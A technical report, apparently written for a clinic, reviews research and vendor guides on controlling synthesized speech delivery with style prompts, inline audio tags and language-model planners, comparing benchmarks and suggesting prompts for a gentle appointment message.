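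"Conflict" prompts combine cues that clash, such as a playful, childlike tone and authority. The text to be spoken stays fairly plain, so these prompts don't test whether a synthesizer can read happy words in a sad voice.

Chen and colleagues checked the judge against 30 native English speakers. Two people's scores correlated at 0.773 on average, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.748 with the average human score. The researchers conclude that the judge approaches human agreement. This seems a little generous, because averaging many people's scores removes much of their individual noise. A typical person would probably agree more with the group average than with another individual, so the judge may be further below human agreement than the two numbers suggest.

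Most of the systems in the table date from 2025, and some have newer versions. Chen and colleagues publish an online leaderboard where developers can look for later results before choosing a synthesizer.

### Why gpt-4o-mini-tts leads one study and trails in another

gpt-4o-mini-tts did well in E-VOC and poorly in MINT-Bench, but these results can be reconciled because E-VOC compared it only with four research models and included no synthesizer from Google or ElevenLabs. The studies agree where they overlap. E-VOC, MINT-Bench and InstructTTSEval all put gpt-4o-mini-tts ahead of both Parler models.

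The studies also measure different things. Listeners in E-VOC rated how intense an emotion was, and a synthesizer did well if they rated "extremely" as stronger than "slightly". The judge in MINT-Bench decides whether each sample clearly reaches its target, and is instructed not to give full marks for weak or ambiguous evidence. A synthesizer could get the order of intensity right and still make most of its samples too mild to pass MINT-Bench.

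The preset voices of gpt-4o-mini-tts can't explain much of its poor instruction following on MINT-Bench. The model scored 1.70 on prompts about age, gender and vocal texture, where preset voices could limit it, but only 1.78 on prompts about style.

A Gemini model scored the speech in both studies that rank Gemini synthesizers above gpt-4o-mini-tts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write the prompts for MINT-Bench. The check by human listeners in MINT-Bench covered four systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash but not gpt-4o-mini-tts, so it could not have shown that the Gemini model scored OpenAI's system too low.

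A strong bias towards Gemini seems unlikely to fully explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over gpt-4o-mini-tts. On the Chinese prompts, the same judge gave Qwen3TTS a higher combined score than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.12 to 2.95. The gap in English is also large. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably follows prompts better than gpt-4o-mini-tts, but the size of its lead is uncertain until people compare the two directly.

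### Prompts also change things nobody asked for

A synthesizer can follow a prompt and still spoil the delivery by changing something the prompt didn't mention. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, measured this in CosyVoice3, VoxCPM2 and Fish-Speech-S2, which takes its instruction as a tag inside the text. They generated each sentence with and without a descriptor such as "deep", using the same speaker and random seed, and compared the two versions.

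For "deep", the expected changes were lower pitch and less energy at high frequencies. Between 71% and 84% of the outputs moved in that direction, depending on the system, but many changed only slightly. Only 32 of CosyVoice3's 180 "deep" outputs changed more than neutral readings do when the seed changes. The count was 24 for VoxCPM2 and 2 for Fish-Speech-S2.

When a system responded clearly, it usually changed something else too. The researchers counted an unrequested change as substantial if, for example, the speaking rate changed by at least 0.4 words per second. That is 24 words per minute, or three-quarters of the average slowing among the oncology clinicians who gave bad news. For each pairing of system and descriptor with at least ten clear responses, 54.5% to 95.8% of those responses included at least one substantial unrequested change. For "deep", CosyVoice3 also changed its pace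 and loudness, and VoxCPM2 became quieter.

Some side effects would be welcome at the clinic. A quieter voice suits a gentle delivery, and a listener might expect a "deep" reading to be slower. But a developer can't assume that a prompt will have the same side effects on another synthesizer. Participants in a ten-person listening test noticed the requested change in 51.1% of pairs, an unrequested change in 51.1%, and both in 22.2%.

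All three systems lowered their pitch when directly instructed to, by 4.8 to 7.3 hertz on average. The oncology clinicians' pitch fell by about 10 hertz, so these drops are small but of some use.

Even a neutral or nonsensical instruction changed the voice in some systems. If the clinic adds an instruction to one line and not the next, the voice may shift between them regardless of what the instruction says. It is safer to include an instruction with every line, even the ordinary ones.

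### Weak and strong prompts for the clinic's line

A good prompt describes the delivery in words that probably appeared in the synthesizer's training captions. The strong versions below use the working profiles of a gentle and a serious delivery. They are suggestions for a listening test and were not tried in any of these studies.

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | "Read this with empathy and emotion." |
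| Strong, gentle | "Speak softly and calmly, slightly slower than normal conversation, with a slightly low, smooth pitch. Sound kind and relaxed from beginning to end." |
| Strong, serious | "Speak in a steady, even voice at normal volume, at a normal or slightly slow pace, with little change in pitch. Sound composed and attentive from beginning to end." |

The weak prompt doesn't specify the pace, loudness or pitch. "Emotion" could mean any emotion, so a synthesizer might easily produce a sad or breathless reading that suggests bad news.

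The gentle prompt names loudness, pace and pitch because even the narrowest captions tend to cover them. "Kind" may have some effect on a synthesizer with richer captions and will probably do no harm on others. Asking for softness along with low pitch should keep the voice from sounding dominant. "Slightly" should help with gpt-4o-mini-tts, which handled degrees well in E-VOC, but may do little on a synthesizer that does not respond to them.

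Neither strong prompt mentions a nurse or test results, because role-play prompts were the least reliable kind in InstructTTSEval and a medical scene could make the voice sound worried. ElevenLabs-ttv-v3 may be an exception, since its MINT-Bench score was much higher for scenarios (3.95) than for simple sentences (3.06). One of the benchmark's scenario prompts describes a gentle mother reading a bedtime story and also specifies a softer, lower voice and a slow pace. The clinic could similarly add "like a kind receptionist" to the gentle prompt and keep the acoustic details.

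The prompts also leave out negative instructions such as "don't sound sad", because none of E-VOC, InstructTTSEval and MINT-Bench reports how well synthesizers follow them, and "relaxed" conveys much the same request. The prompts don't mention the pause after "back" either, because a request about one point in the sentence may be as unreliable as a request to stress one word.

Repeated runs of the same prompt can differ, so one good sample doesn't show that the prompt works. The clinic should generate the line several times with each prompt and several times with a plain one, such as "Read this normally." If listeners can't tell the gentle versions from the plain ones, a stronger adverb is worth trying before a longer description.

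## What do inline audio tags change?

A style prompt describes the whole line, and synthesizers follow it poorly when it asks for a change at one word. An audio tag marks the point in the text where the delivery should change. The clinic could write `Your results are back, [softly] and the doctor would like to see you today.` to try to get a plain opening and a softer end. A language model can also write the tag in its reply, so the developer doesn't need a separate field for it.

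The cost is that the text now mixes words to speak with words to obey, and the synthesizer has to tell them apart.

### How a synthesizer learns tags

To learn tags, a synthesizer needs recordings whose transcripts note how each phrase sounds. Fish Audio trained its S2 synthesizer on more than 10 million hours of audio, far too much for people to annotate. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* describes how the company automated the annotation.

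1. The engineers fine-tuned an existing audio-language model to transcribe speech and describe the voice at the same time. Its training examples came from automatic labelling of video, which people then checked.
2. This captioning model transcribed the recordings and wrote notes such as [inhale], [angry] and [in a hurry] into the text, at the points where it detected them.
3. The synthesizer trained on the annotated transcripts and learned to predict the audio that goes with each one.

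Suppose a nurse in a training recording takes a breath and then says quietly, "You can come in now." The transcript might be "[inhale] [quietly] You can come in now." To predict this recording well, the synthesizer has to produce a breath at the first tag and softer speech after the second. Once the synthesizer has trained on many such examples, a developer who writes [quietly] should get the kind of speech that usually followed that tag.

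S2's tags are ordinary words in brackets. There is no fixed list, so a developer can invent a tag, and the text model inside the synthesizer may connect it with similar words. Like style prompts, though, tags can't distinguish two deliveries that the captioning model described in the same way.

Fish Audio then used reinforcement learning to make S2 more obedient. The synthesizer reads the same text several times, and the captioning model transcribes each reading. A reading loses reward if words or tags are missing from the new transcript. Sound quality and similarity to the intended voice also count. The training signal for reading *i* is its reward minus the average of the group:

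*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

For example, four readings might receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Subtracting the average, 0.6, gives training signals of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. Training then makes the first two readings more likely and the last two less likely. If the last two scored low because they didn't follow the [quietly] tag, S2 becomes more likely to follow it.

This method can only reward what the captioning model detects. Laughs are easier to detect than kindness, so the method probably strengthens laughs more.

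### Manner, bodily sounds and sound effects

Makers group their tags slightly differently, but most tags fall into three kinds. Limebear's *What are Audio Tags?*, ElevenLabs' own guide, includes all three and adds accents and character voices.

| Kind of tag | Examples | Effect on the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | [softly], [sorrowful], [excited] | The following words sound different |
| Bodily sound | [sighs], [laughs], [clears throat] | The speaker makes a sound between the words |
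| Sound effect | [applause], [gunshot] | A noise that the speaker didn't make |

Pause tags such as [short pause] add only silence.

The clinic needs a manner tag, because the call should not include sound effects or bodily sounds. A bodily sound takes up its own time in the recording and has its own meaning, so it is almost like adding a word the doctor never approved.

A tag's name does not always make clear whether it changes the voice or adds a sound. For example, [crying] could mean a tearful voice or a burst of sobs. ElevenLabs' *How do audio tags work with Eleven v3?* lists [crying] as an emotion and [whispers] as a direction for delivery. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the guide to its newer Gemini 3.8 models, lists whispering among momentary vocal sounds but also recommends "whispering" as a style for a whole turn.

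### How far a tag's effect reaches

A sigh tag produces one sigh where the developer places it. The effect of a tag that sets a manner of speaking is harder to predict because nothing in the text marks where it stops. SSML doesn't have this problem because its elements have closing tags.

In Inworld's speech synthesis guide, *Steering*, a manner tag applies from where the developer writes it until the developer changes it. In Google's *Guide to prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech)*, Ding and Davaajav (2026) imply something similar when they tell developers to insert a tag exactly where the change should occur. Their example, a bank's fraud alert, starts with [neutral], changes to [seriousness] for the unusual activity and to [slow] for the card number, then moves to [positive] for the instruction to press a key. No tag explicitly restores the normal speed. Presumably [positive]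 does, although the word doesn't refer to speed.

The audio already generated can also prolong a tag's effect. In a synthesizer that predicts audio tokens in order, each token depends on the earlier ones, so after several whispered words, more whispering is the most likely continuation. A tag might also affect the words before it if the synthesizer processes the full text before generating audio. These are inferences from the design, and the makers publish no figures on how often either happens.

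If the clinic wants only part of a message to sound softer, it should mark the return to normal with another tag, such as [neutral]. For one short sentence, a single tag at the beginning is simpler and less error-prone.

### What the makers promise, and what they warn about

Eleven v4, the successor to v3, accepts long descriptions of manner in brackets. One of ElevenLabs' examples asks for a warm, conversational tone with faint amusement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, released in preview in April 2026, had a broadly similar system, but Gemini 3.8 keeps descriptions of manner out of the spoken text.

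| | Eleven v3 and v4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Gemini 3.8 TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of tag | Square brackets | Square brackets | Angle brackets |
| Manner | Tag | Tag or style instruction | Separate style field |
| Sighs, laughs and pauses | Tag | Tag | Tag |
| Sound effects | Tag | Possible, according to Google | Google advises against them |

The tags are not interchangeable between systems. Ding and Davaajav describe more than 200 for Gemini 3.1, all in English even when the speech is in another language. They also warn developers never to put two tags side by side, because this can cause errors, but Limebear's examples for ElevenLabs do so.

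ElevenLabs says in its *Best practices* that tags are "not perfect yet" and that the synthesizer can treat a tag meant to set the delivery as a request for a sound effect. It recommends wording that plainly describes a voice, such as [low, gravelly voice].

The choice of voice also limits what a tag can do. In an earlier guide, *Prompting Eleven v3 (alpha)*, ElevenLabs called the voice the most important parameter and warned that a shouting voice probably wouldn't whisper well. The company says v4 is better at deliveries missing from a voice's recordings, though still less reliable than with familiar ones. If a clinic starts with an excitable advertising voice, adding [gently] probably won't fix the delivery.

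The alpha guide also warned that very short texts gave inconsistent results and suggested using more than 250 characters. The clinic's line has 66 characters. The warning may no longer apply to v4, but it is a reason to test the tag on the actual line rather than a long sample paragraph.

Google says its change for Gemini 3.8 lets developers control delivery without the synthesizer reading stage directions aloud. The text field is now a word-for-word transcript, and only brief events such as `<sigh>` or `<short pause>` stay in it as tags. "Softly" goes in the style field, so this report counts it as a style prompt. A developer who wants the manner to change partway has to split the text into separate turns. Google recommends trying an empty style field first, because most requests need no instruction. Its ready-made voices include one it describes as "gentle" and another as "soft".

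### Tags compared with numeric speech markup

A tag such as [softly] has no units, so a developer can't know in advance how much quieter the voice will become. SSML, by contrast, can specify amounts. Google Cloud's *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML)* gives the example `<break time="3s"/>`, which inserts a three-second pause. A developer could also copy the oncology clinicians' average change by setting the rate to 84% and the pitch to −6%.

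Exact amounts are less convenient for setting a melody. Vigneaux and Cole (2026) argue in *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* that SSML makes the developer specify how the pitch moves over time, and that the right movement depends on the speaker and the sentence. They add that people seem to choose from a small set of melodies instead of a continuous range. A good tag would let the developer name the melody and have the synthesizer work out the pitch values.

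Eleven v3 and v4 don't accept SSML, so Limebear offers a table of replacements. For slow speech, Limebear suggests [drawn out] or [slowly], which seems reasonable. For lower pitch, it suggests [softly] or [sorrowful], and for emphasis, [shouts] or capital letters. SSML can change pitch alone, but an emotional tag tends to add other features of that emotion, so a clinic that used [sorrowful] to lower the pitch by a semitone might also make its assistant sound mournful.

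ElevenLabs still has one numeric control, a speed setting that runs from 0.7 to 1.2. A setting of 0.84 should slow the clinic's line about as much as the clinicians slowed their speech for bad news. If the chosen model accepts this setting, it slows the line more predictably than [slowly], and a tag can then be used for softness and warmth.

### Fish Audio's test of its own tags

Fish Audio built a benchmark to measure how often tags work, using about 500 English utterances from the sitcom *Friends* and about 500 Chinese ones from video games. Its captioning system added the tags, and experts corrected them. Fish Audio then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each tag had produced its effect at the right place in the synthesized speech, and to rate the speech from 1 to 5.

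| Language and synthesizer | Tags that worked | Naturalness | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, S2 | 88.1% | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| English, S1 (the previous version) | 62.6% | 3.71 | 3.93 |
| Chinese, S2 | 98.4% | 4.40 | 4.94 |
| Chinese, S1 | 94.2% | 4.15 | 4.65 |

The improvement in English is large enough to believe, but the absolute figures deserve less trust. Gemini, which served as the judge, agreed with annotators on only 76.2% of tag decisions across 200 clips, and about 55% agreement would be expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.47). The true success rate for English could therefore be well above or below 88%.

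The benchmark also suits S2, because its tags came from the same captioning system that annotated S2's training data. Fish Audio tested no competitors on it. Most of the example tags are laughs, breaths, whispers and emphasis, which are all easier to detect than gentleness. The company acknowledges that the mix of tags is unbalanced but publishes no per-tag scores, so the results are weak evidence of whether [gently] works.

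The company also compared S2 with and without instructions. Gemini 3 Pro added them to 499 texts, and an automatic judge estimated how human the speech sounded. The score rose slightly, from 0.483 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't measure whether the speech sounded kind.

### Eighteen tags and one question mark

Vigneaux and Cole of Northwestern University tested S2 independently and measured the audio instead of asking a model to judge it. They wanted to control the melody at the end of a sentence, which in English often falls in a statement ("It's Marilyn.") and rises in a question ("It's Marilyn?").

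The study used eighteen tags. Some described certainty, such as [confident], [very uncertain] and [questioning]. Others described an attitude, such as [surprised] and [sarcastic], or an action, such as [asking a question] and [correcting a mistake]. Each tag went before three short statements, including "He modeled Harmony." Ten voices produced 540 recordings with these tags (18 × 3 × 10), plus 30 without any of the eighteen tags.

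For each recording, the researchers subtracted the average pitch in the first fifth of the last word from the average in the last fifth. They measured pitch on the ERB scale, on which equal steps sound about equally large. They counted the word as rising if the difference was above 0.38.

| Condition | Recordings that rose |
|---|---|
| Tagged, with a full stop | 48 of 540 (9%) |
| Untagged, with a full stop | 4 of 30 (13%) |
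| Tagged, no final punctuation | 102 of 540 (19%) |
| Untagged, no final punctuation | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The pooled counts are a slightly unfair test because they include [confident] and [stating a fact], which nobody would expect to produce a rise. But none of the eighteen tags worked when analyzed individually either. With a full stop, the average change for each tag was between −0.38 and 0.00 ERB, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tags. Removing the full stop, in case it had overridden the tags' effect, made no clear difference.

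Changing the full stop to a question mark had an average effect on pitch of 2.09 ERB in the same voices. If a voice starts the word at 165 hertz, a rise of that size takes it to about 264 hertz. In the researchers' main set of S2 recordings, pitch rose in 98% of the sentences with a question mark and 17% of those with a full stop.

A punctuation mark produced the rise that the [asking a question] tag couldn't, so S2 is clearly able to produce one. To trace where the rise comes from, Vigneaux and Cole swapped parts of the computation between matching statements and questions. Swapping the token that S2's large model emits at each step moved the melody only 9% of the way to the other version. Swapping the nine tokens from the smaller network moved it 91% of the way, and so did giving that network the large model's internal state from the other sentence. According to the Fish Audio report, the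 large model's token carries coarse prosody, but information about the final melody seems to pass mostly through the internal state.

A tag enters the same large model as the question mark, so it could in principle affect delivery in the same way. It may fail because few captions would contain [hedging, not quite sure] and people hedge in many ways, whereas question marks are extremely common in transcripts and go with a fairly consistent intonation.

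An example recording controlled melody better than a tag did. When the researchers gave S2 clips of each speaker using a rising melody, 38 of 90 new sentences rose, compared with 1 of 90 after clips with a falling melody. The average difference was 1.19 ERB, a little over half the effect of the question mark. This modestly supports the clinic's option of recording an actor and using the clips as references.

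The study doesn't show whether tags can make a voice gentle. None of the tags specified a gentle or serious delivery. The study measured pitch on the last word, not warmth, loudness or pace, and no listeners rated the recordings. A recording tagged [doubtful] could have sounded hesitant throughout and still counted as a failure because its last word didn't rise in pitch.

The setup may also have weakened the tags' effect. Every sentence, including the untagged ones, had an [emphasis] tag on the final name. The clips that supplied each voice also contained eight different melodies, which could have given S2 conflicting cues. The results are good evidence that a tag at the start of a short statement in S2 won't control its final melody, but weak evidence about Eleven v4 or Gemini, which Vigneaux and Cole didn't test.

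The clinic can't use a question mark as a substitute, because "The doctor would like to see you today?" makes the assistant sound unsure of the message.

### How tags misfire

The most obvious failure is a synthesizer that reads the direction aloud. LiveKit's *A Practical Guide to Prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* describes a case where the model spoke "DIRECTOR'S", from a section heading. Google's documentation for the model, which LiveKit quotes, warns that vague prompts can cause this. LiveKit's remedy is to state at the top of the prompt that everything before the transcript is direction only, and to label where the transcript begins.

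Synthesizers are more likely to read a direction aloud when it isn't a bracketed tag. Scenario, a platform that offers Google's synthesizers, tested Gemini 3.8 with "(whispering nervously)" in parentheses and with a plain sentence asking for slow, calm speech. According to Scenario's *Gemini TTS*, the model spoke both word for word. ElevenLabs also describes an older technique of adding narration such as "she said, her voice trembling". The synthesizer speaks the narration too, and an editor has to cut it out afterward, which a clinic can't do in a live call.

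An ignored tag is harder to notice than one read aloud. Scenario found that Gemini 3.8 neither speaks nor follows the square-bracket tags that worked in version 3.1. If the clinic upgraded without changing its tags, the assistant would stop sounding gentle, but the transcript would show no error. Changing to a smaller model can have the same effect. Inworld's `inworld-tts-2-flash` ignores manner tags but still follows [laugh], so testing only [laugh] would wrongly suggest that manner tags work too.

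LiveKit also claims that undocumented emotion tags have a weaker effect in Gemini 3.1. In its informal test, [apologetically], [softly] and [carefully] produced flatter speech than six tags that it calls documented, including [gently] and [warmly]. LiveKit is a vendor, and it doesn't say how many samples it made or who judged them. None of the six tags is in Ding and Davaajav's list of the most common tags either, so Google's documentation may not explain the difference.

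Better evidence that descriptive tags can be weak comes from the Northwestern results and from Zhou and Wu's finding that S2 rarely responded clearly to "deep". But both concern S2, which has no official tag list. No study compares documented with undocumented tags in Gemini. The clinic can settle the question for its own line by comparing repeated recordings with [gently], with [softly] and with no tag, as it would for style prompts.

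A tag's effect can also be too strong. A caller may find [whispers] uncomfortably intimate or be unable to hear it on a poor line. If the whispering continues into the next sentence, the appointment time could be inaudible. A tag such as [sorrowful] would make a neutral message sound like bad news.

Sometimes a tag adds a sound when the developer wanted a change in tone. [sighs] is the riskiest for a clinic, because a developer might add it to show sympathy. Replicate, a company that hosts Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, says the [sigh] tag inserts a sigh but doesn't say what kind. The examples in ElevenLabs' guide suggest how ambiguous a sigh is. Speakers sigh about nearly abandoning a story, about a long day when nobody listens, and in disbelief at what someone has done. A synthesizer trained on similar speech could easily produce an impatient sigh, and a patient who hears one before "Your results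 are back" may think that the assistant is tired of them or that the news is terrible.

LiveKit permits [sighs] when an agent apologizes or responds to an upset customer, but forbids it for scheduling and confirming details. The clinic's line is closer to scheduling. LiveKit's rule is based on judgment rather than a listening test, but it seems right here because the patient hasn't yet expressed any distress.

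### Tagging the clinic's line

A developer trying hard to sound caring might write this:

```text
[sighs] [concerned] Your results are back... [whispers] and the doctor would like to see you TODAY.
```

Almost every addition makes the line worse. The sigh may sound impatient or ominous, and "concerned" can come out as anxious. The two adjacent tags break Google's rule for Gemini 3.1. ElevenLabs notes that an ellipsis adds a pause and weight, which here creates suspense about the results. Nothing ends the whisper, and the capital letters signal emphasis on "today", so the sentence finishes in an urgent whisper.

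A better version for Eleven v4 has one tag and leaves the doctor's sentence alone:

```text
[calm, soft and kind voice] Your results are back, and the doctor would like to see you today.
```

The word "voice" should make the synthesizer less likely to treat the tag as a sound effect. The tag comes first and describes only the manner of speaking, so the delivery shouldn't change halfway. For a serious delivery, the clinic could try [calm, steady voice]. Gemini 3.1 has a [seriousness] tag, but someone should listen to it before the clinic uses it, because Google doesn't define how it sounds and Microsoft's "serious" style is strict and commanding. For Gemini 3.8, "calm, soft and kind" belongs in the style field, with no tag in the text.

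Neither tagged version comes from a published test, and results can vary between runs. Runware, which sells access to Eleven v3, recommends making two or three recordings when using less dependable tags and choosing the best one. Because the clinic's line never changes, the clinic can generate it twenty times, have a person pick the kindest reading, and play that recording on every call. It can't do this with lines that a language model writes during the call, so the patient hears any bad reading before anyone at the clinic does.

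## Can a language model choose a fitting delivery and keep to it?

Suppose a language model writes the clinic's replies during the call. The patient hears that the results are back and asks, "Is it bad? I haven't slept." Nobody has approved a delivery for the answer, so a planner has to choose one almost immediately.

The planner can choose a poor delivery even if the synthesizer follows the request exactly, so it makes sense to test the choice separately. Testing the choice also takes less work than testing the audio, because a developer can read the planner's requests as text before generating any speech.

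### How a planner passes on its choice

The planner can write the delivery and the reply together, in separate fields:

```json
{
  "delivery": "gentle",
  "style_prompt": "Speak softly and calmly, slightly slower than normal.",
  "text": "I can't see the results, but the doctor is free at three."
}
```

The application sends the synthesizer whichever field it accepts, which would be the label for Microsoft's service and the style prompt for Gemini 3.8. For Eleven v4, the planner would instead start the text with a tag such as `[calm, soft and kind voice]`.

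The developer should restrict "delivery" to a short list and check it in code, since some services silently ignore a label they don't recognize. A language model writes from left to right, so if the delivery field comes first, the model can fit the words to the chosen delivery, and the synthesizer can start before the reply is finished. If the field comes last, the model can base the delivery on the exact words, but the patient waits longer.

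### Choosing from the words of the reply

The news assistant built by Matsuura and colleagues chooses an emotion based on its finished reply. The researchers trained a small classifier on emotion-labelled headlines and other text to make this choice, because language models prompted to choose an emotion tended to pick sadness and surprise too often.

Listeners were asked whether the system seemed to "vary its emotional state of speech to demonstrate expressiveness" and to suit the mood, so the assistant's large lead over a default voice looks less impressive. A voice that never varies will do badly on that question even if its one tone is acceptable. Engagement was also higher with the emotional version, but not significantly (p = 0.09), and it averaged only about 3 out of 5. Matsuura and colleagues suspect that the voice jumped abruptly between emotions because the classifier ignored the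 earlier conversation.

A more basic problem with using this design in the clinic is that its classifier would probably call "The doctor is free at three" neutral whether the patient was bored or terrified, because the sentence itself is neutral.

### Choosing from the caller's state

Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, start from the user's emotion instead. Their speech-to-speech model can also receive two numbers in its system prompt, the user's valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1. The model then has to work out what kind of reply suits that feeling.

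The model learned this from about 18,000 synthetic exchanges. In one part of the data, each of 500 neutrally worded, neutrally spoken questions has twelve replies, one for each emotion the user might have. The two numbers are the model's only cue to the right reply. The researchers decided in advance how each reply should sound. They also placed each emotion on the two scales, partly by judgment. Five of the twelve are below.

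| User's emotion | Valence | Arousal | Style of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | −0.40 | 0.65 | Soft, soothing, steady |
| Sad | −0.75 | −0.65 | Warm, gentle, reassuring |
| Angry | −0.85 | 0.85 | Calm, firm, controlled |
| Tired | −0.15 | −0.75 | Low energy, slow, gentle |
| Excited | 0.75 | 0.90 | Upbeat, bright, lively |

The numbers can come from any source, such as a camera, a heart monitor or a sentence in which users describe their feelings. A classifier gives each emotion *k* a probability *p*ₖ, and the system averages the emotions' positions *μ*ₖ:

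(valence, arousal) = *p*₁*μ*₁ + *p*₂*μ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*μ*ₙ

If the classifier assigns 0.5 each to angry and sad, the result is (−0.80, 0.10). The nearest of the twelve emotions is "frustrated", at (−0.80, 0.35), which was neither of the two emotions the classifier scored. This does little harm here, because the prescribed reply to a frustrated user is calm, patient and steady.

When the input speech was neutral and the emotion was stated, an automatic judge gave Sympatheia's replies 4.37 out of 5. Kimi-Audio, the best competitor, got 3.64, and GLM-4-Voice, the model Dindar and colleagues started from, got 1.76. When the input speech was emotional and no emotion was stated, Sympatheia scored only slightly higher than Qwen3-Omni (4.74 to 4.69). Twenty people who rated replies to neutral speech gave Sympatheia 3.86, Qwen3-Omni 3.32 and GLM-4-Voice 2.23.

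The training clearly helped, but these scores mix the voice with the words. The instructions told the human raters not to give a high score to a reply that was merely kind or polite, and to look for one that specifically acknowledged the user's feelings. A doctor's approved sentence in a perfectly gentle voice might do badly on that test. (The automatic judge also belongs to the same model family as the tools that made the training data, as Dindar and colleagues acknowledge.)

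In the acoustic measurements, the user's arousal correlated at 0.40 with the reply's average pitch, at 0.46 with its pitch variation and at 0.29 with its speaking rate. More agitated users therefore tended to get higher, livelier and faster replies. This delivery suits an excited user but not an anxious one. Because the correlations pool all twelve emotions, they don't show whether anxious users got the steady voice prescribed in the table.

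Errors in the numbers also lowered the judge's score. It fell from 4.32 to 3.79 when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both values, and to 3.30 with five times as much noise. Because the smaller error caused about half of the total drop, the model may depend partly on the exact twelve positions it saw in training. Imperfect estimates were still much better than none, since the score was 3.39 with estimates from live video of people's faces and 1.98 without them.

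A phone assistant has no camera, but it may have useful text, such as "I haven't slept". Written descriptions of feelings helped the system most (3.57 against 1.63).

### Leaving the choice inside the model

A label or a pair of numbers is a coarse summary of what a speaker intends. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to do without either in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*. Their speech-to-speech model, SASLM, never produces an explicit description of the delivery.

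As the language model inside SASLM produces each piece of text, it holds an internal state, a long list of numbers that reflects the conversation so far. A small network compresses that state into an "intent" vector *z*, which then adjusts how the speech component says that piece of text. Training minimizes

loss = error in predicting the speech + *β* × information carried by *z*

The second term limits how much information *z* carries. The speech component already receives the words, so *z* should carry only what they leave out, such as emphasis and emotion. Training also favors values of *z* close to 0.95 times the previous one, which keeps the delivery from changing abruptly. If one number in *z* is 1.0 at some point, its expected value ten pieces of text later is about 0.6, unless the conversation gives a reason to change it.

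The compression seems to work: a simple classifier identified the emotion 64.5% of the time from *z*, compared with 41.4% from the language model's internal states and 18.1% from the words' own vectors. The internal states evidently contained some information about the right emotion that ordinary speech generation wasn't using well.

SASLM is then trained on its own output. It generates criteria for the emotion, prosody and naturalness of a reply, produces 32 readings, and scores each reading 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. A reading that a speech recognizer can't transcribe accurately enough gets zero overall. Training favours readings that beat one from an ordinary synthesizer with no knowledge of the conversation. This step raised the overall score only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.33 out of 5.

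Labels shaped the training speech for this approach, even though it is called "proxy-free". To complete missing halves of dialogues, the researchers had a language model choose one emotion from a closed list of 20, which includes "Gentle" and "Playful". The model also wrote a short instruction for a synthesizer, such as "Strong sorrowful tone". The instruction could express only normal or high intensity, and the rules banned mixed emotions and the words "slightly" and "mildly". Having "Gentle" on the list helps the clinic, but a planner that followed the same rules couldn't ask for a voice that was slightly gentle, or both gentle and serious.

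On a test of empathetic dialogue, a Gemini model gave SASLM an overall score of 4.33 and Qwen3-Omni, which is ten times larger, 4.25. Three human annotators also preferred SASLM to Qwen3-Omni, with 14.2 percentage points more wins than losses. Against gpt-4o-mini-tts, which received a description of the right delivery for each line, SASLM lost more often than it won, by 16.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to occasional breaks and breathiness in SASLM's audio.

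The result is respectable for a small model, but I don't expect a clinic to want it. Unlike with an explicit label, a developer can't read *z* to find out which delivery the model chose, or change it to "gentle" when the choice is wrong.

### Do spoken replies suit the person speaking?

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the right reply depends on the speaker's voice as well as the words. Each test sentence has neutral wording and comes in two contrasting voices. "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" calls for shared enthusiasm if the speaker sounds happy, and for a sympathetic question if the speaker sounds angry. Other pairs contrast sincere with sarcastic speech, adults with children, and men with women. An automatic judge scores the words and voice of the reply together, from 1 to 5.

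| System | All tests | Emotion, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chain that ignores the user's tone | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o audio | 3.40 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Kimi-Audio after further training | 4.38 | 4.49 |
| Chain given the user's true tone | 4.73 | 4.69 |

A score near 3 often means that a model gave much the same reply to both voices, and got 5 for one and 1 for the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing speech-to-speech models do no better than a chain that discards the tone, which slightly understates the results for GPT-4o and Gemini. Those two beat the chain by 0.5 to 0.7 on emotion, though they still scored well below the maximum.

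Both chains in the table use a language model to write the reply and gpt-4o-mini-tts to speak it. The better chain also receives the correct words and tone of the user's speech, and its language model specifies a style for the reply. So a language model can choose a fitting delivery when it knows how the user sounds, and the main obstacle is getting that information to it.

Human ratings support this, and they also show how much the words affect the score. When four synthesizers spoke the same well-chosen replies, three experts gave them average scores of 3.97 to 4.47. Three speech-to-speech models, which chose their own words, scored 2.68 to 2.91. Switching synthesizers changed the score by at most half a point, but even the lowest-scoring synthesizer beat the best speech-to-speech model by a full point. A high score on this test is therefore only modest evidence that the voice is fitting.

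Further training of Kimi-Audio shows that a speech-to-speech model can learn to use tone. The model first learned to imitate good replies, then trained on new recordings while a fast copy of the judge scored its attempts. Yang and colleagues report that human listeners also heard an improvement, which matters because training against a judge tends to inflate a model's scores on that judge's own test.

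*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) more explicitly separates choosing a delivery from producing it. Some of its prompts ask for a delivery outright, such as a cheerful tone. Others are ordinary dialogue in which the model has to infer a suitable voice, sometimes as the user's state changes from one turn to the next. A model that passes only the explicit prompts can produce a gentle voice but can't infer when to use one. In one example, a user says "My life is a mess" in an exhausted tone and needs comfort in a gentle voice. This is easier than the examples in ParaS2S because a model could pass it from the transcript alone.

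### How planners choose badly

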